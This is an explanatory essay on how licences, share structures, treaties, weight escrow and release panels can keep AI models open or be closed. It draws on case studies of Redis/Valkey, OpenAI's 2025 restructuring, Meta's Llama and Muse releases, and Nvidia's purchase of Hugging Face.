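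Apertus's Apache licence grants rights that are "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so the developers can't withdraw the model from anyone who follows its terms. The MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1 contains neither word, though a court would probably protect people who had relied on it. Neither licence requires the developer to publish anything else.

Linux is hard to close because thousands of people own the copyright to parts of the kernel, and its licence requires anyone who distributes an altered version to share the source code on the same terms, a condition known as copyleft. A company that wanted to close Linux would have to get every owner to agree or replace the code of those who refused. This approach works less well for AI models, because one laboratory usually trains the whole model and courts haven't settled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

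An asset lock keeps an organisation's wealth from its owners. Britain's community interest companies, for example, can't transfer assets for less than their market value, except to a similar body or for the community's benefit. But such a company could still sell its model at full price to a buyer who then closed it, because the lock protects only the value of the company's assets.

The holder of a veto share can block a sale or a change of rules without owning much of the company. The German search company Ecosia gave an outside foundation this power in 2018. But some control shares expire. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, the share disappears after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of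 Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

How firmly a treaty binds its members depends on how hard it is to amend. All of CERN's members must accept any change to its Convention, whereas Intelsat's members privatised it through an amendment that didn't need unanimous consent. Requiring unanimity makes a treaty hard to weaken, but it also makes a mistaken rule hard to fix.

Custodians can hold a model that the founder hasn't published yet. Banks already use a similar arrangement for software, in which a neutral firm keeps a supplier's source code and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. A laboratory could deposit its unreleased weights with instructions to publish them on a certain date. Depositing the weights adds a risk of theft, but the custodians would limit it by sharing control of the decryption key.

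### How Redis's users kept an open version

Redis is a program that keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. On 20 March 2024 the company behind it changed the licence for future versions, so that cloud companies could no longer sell those versions as a hosted service without an agreement. The company complained that cloud companies earned money from its work without contributing enough.

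Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, which several long-standing Redis developers had started from the last open version. Amazon, Google and Oracle supported it, and the first release came out in April. Outside contributors owned the copyright in parts of Redis, but they couldn't block the licence change because the old licence had no copyleft and let anyone use the code in a closed product. Dividing copyright among many contributors therefore gives little protection unless the licence also has copyleft.

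In May 2025 the company began offering an open-source licence again, this time with copyleft. Competition from Valkey was probably one reason. By then many users had left.

### Why a model is harder to carry on

Valkey's developers had a complete program from the first day and could improve it a few lines at a time. Twenty engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which several companies can share if each employs a few. People who carry on an open-weight model also start with something that works, but a new frontier model would cost about $5.5 billion by the estimate given earlier, roughly 900 times the yearly cost of those engineers. They would have to raise most of that money before anyone could use the new model.

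Fine-tuning can postpone the problem, because outsiders can afford to improve weights they already have, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. But the old weights soon fall behind newer models anyway. In the earlier example, customers might use the open copy for a year and then return to the company's newer model. The company would lose $30 million in the first year and gain $100 million in each later year.

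A successor has a better chance with a fully open model because it can rebuild the model. For example, a few universities could jointly pay to repeat Apertus 1.5's training, though that wouldn't give them a frontier model.

Whoever pays for a frontier project's next training run has the most power to keep the project open. A treaty body that commissioned a $5.5 billion model could hold back a fifth of the money, $1.1 billion, until the developer published the weights. If the developer kept the weights closed, it would lose that money, and the treaty's members could put it towards a replacement.

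### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders made only a weak promise of openness. OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and whose patents, "if any", would be shared with the world. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI went further and promised to release software under open-source licences and make research freely available. But it also said in the application that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A lawyer for non-profits told the Associated Press that an organisation may change its plans if it reports the change in its tax returns.

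In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm because it needed more money than donors would give. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for profits capped at 100 times its initial investment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* dates OpenAI's decision to keep its models proprietary to that first investment. OpenAI published no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025, and its strongest models are still closed.

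The board of OpenAI's non-profit used its legal control in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board controlled the organisation's name and everything stored on its computers, but the staff who could continue the work were ready to do so elsewhere.

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company within two years. OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The law professor Michael Dorff explained in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* that a majority of ordinary shares would give the non-profit control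 only "for a while", because the company could issue more. A special class of shares with the right to elect directors would keep the non-profit in control for longer.

OpenAI used a special class of shares when it completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company on completion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the foundation with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

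The foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, regardless of the size of its ordinary stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk limits.

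These powers protect the mission more than openness. The memorandum does not require publishing weights or research. Directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, but they may consider those interests when deciding whether to publish a harmless model. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, had warned that directors of the new company would by default have a weaker duty to the mission than before.

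The foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which leaves time to go to court but doesn't give the attorney general a veto. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, although one of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year. The campaigner Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is a partial counterexample, but it was quickly reversed, which supports his wider point.

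The foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By April 2026 OpenAI had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would have reduced a 26% stake to about 22% if its owner received none of the new shares, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* still put the foundation's stake at roughly 26%. With either stake, the foundation keeps control as long as it holds the Class N stock. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026).

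Few people can enforce OpenAI's promises. Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued, alleging that OpenAI had breached its charitable purpose, and lost in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and the judge agreed, so neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's non-profit, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". But only Delaware's voters elect the attorney general. Everyone else can do little more than write a letter, as the campaign group Public Citizen (2024) did when it asked California's attorney general to consider seeking to dissolve the non-profit.

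Under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). If OpenAI stopped work, Microsoft could use those methods to continue some of it, while the public would have only the models and papers already published.

### Meta's return to closed models, and back

No special share or trust tied Meta to open models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that open source would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Meta also had a commercial reason, according to NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*, because it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI and hoped to gain influence by having other companies build on its Llama models. By March 2025 people had downloaded Llama a billion times.

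Meta then reorganised its AI work and spent heavily on a new research team. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Llama's users kept their copies but had no right to the successor, and none had Meta's budget to train one.

The company changed course again on 10 August, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, on 15 October. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reported that Meta had announced a newer model days earlier and kept it closed.

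Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This might stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't oblige Meta to publish a model that meets the criteria. He also controls most of Meta's votes, so he can replace the directors. Meta's openness seems to depend mainly on whether it helps the company compete, so it is useful while it lasts but too unreliable for a ministry's ten-year plan.

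### Hugging Face and its buyer

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Commenters pointed out that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

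Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Users would struggle to enforce Huang's promise because he made it in a blog post. A competition authority could make the promise binding as a condition of approving the sale. The European Commission did this in 2020, when it let Google buy Fitbit only after Google promised not to use Fitbit's health data for advertising.

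If Nvidia later restricted Hugging Face, developers could upload their models elsewhere, since they don't give up their rights by using the site. Moving 18 million users and rebuilding the links between models, datasets and programs would be harder. Meta has reduced its dependence on Hugging Face by also offering Muse Spark Open's weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). An open project could do the same from its first release, and also put its weights in a public archive that no chipmaker or cloud company owns.

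### Closing for safety without closing for profit

An open project has good reasons not to promise unconditionally that it will publish every model. If it did, it would have to publish a model that its own tests had found useful for making a dangerous virus. It might even avoid such tests, because it couldn't act on the results. Its founders also can't foresee what their models will be able to do in ten years.

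A company that closes a dangerous model also gains a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or competition mattered more. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and methods.

One remedy is to keep the project from profiting by closing. Suppose it withholds a model and offers vetted users hosted access, which brings in $500 million a year and costs $200 million to provide. Its founding rules could send the $300 million surplus to hospitals and small public bodies that need to repair their systems. The project shouldn't lose money by closing either, or it would have a reason to publish something dangerous. So a funder that held back $1.1 billion until publication would also have to pay if an independent panel confirmed that the model was unsafe to publish.

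The panel's voting rules could make a short delay easy and a long one difficult. On a panel of nine people with no financial interest in the project, any three members could delay a release once, for 60 days. Keeping the weights private after that would take six votes, published reasons and a new vote every six months. If the vote failed, the custodians would release the weights. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its published powers include no such time limit.

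Automatic release suits models with hacking skills, because even a short delay helps. It is too risky for models that could help make biological weapons, because if the panel deadlocked, a model could be released years before defences were ready. The weights of those models should stay private until six members vote to publish them. In both cases the panel should judge how much risk publishing would add, so it should normally let the project publish a model if a rival has already published an equally capable one.
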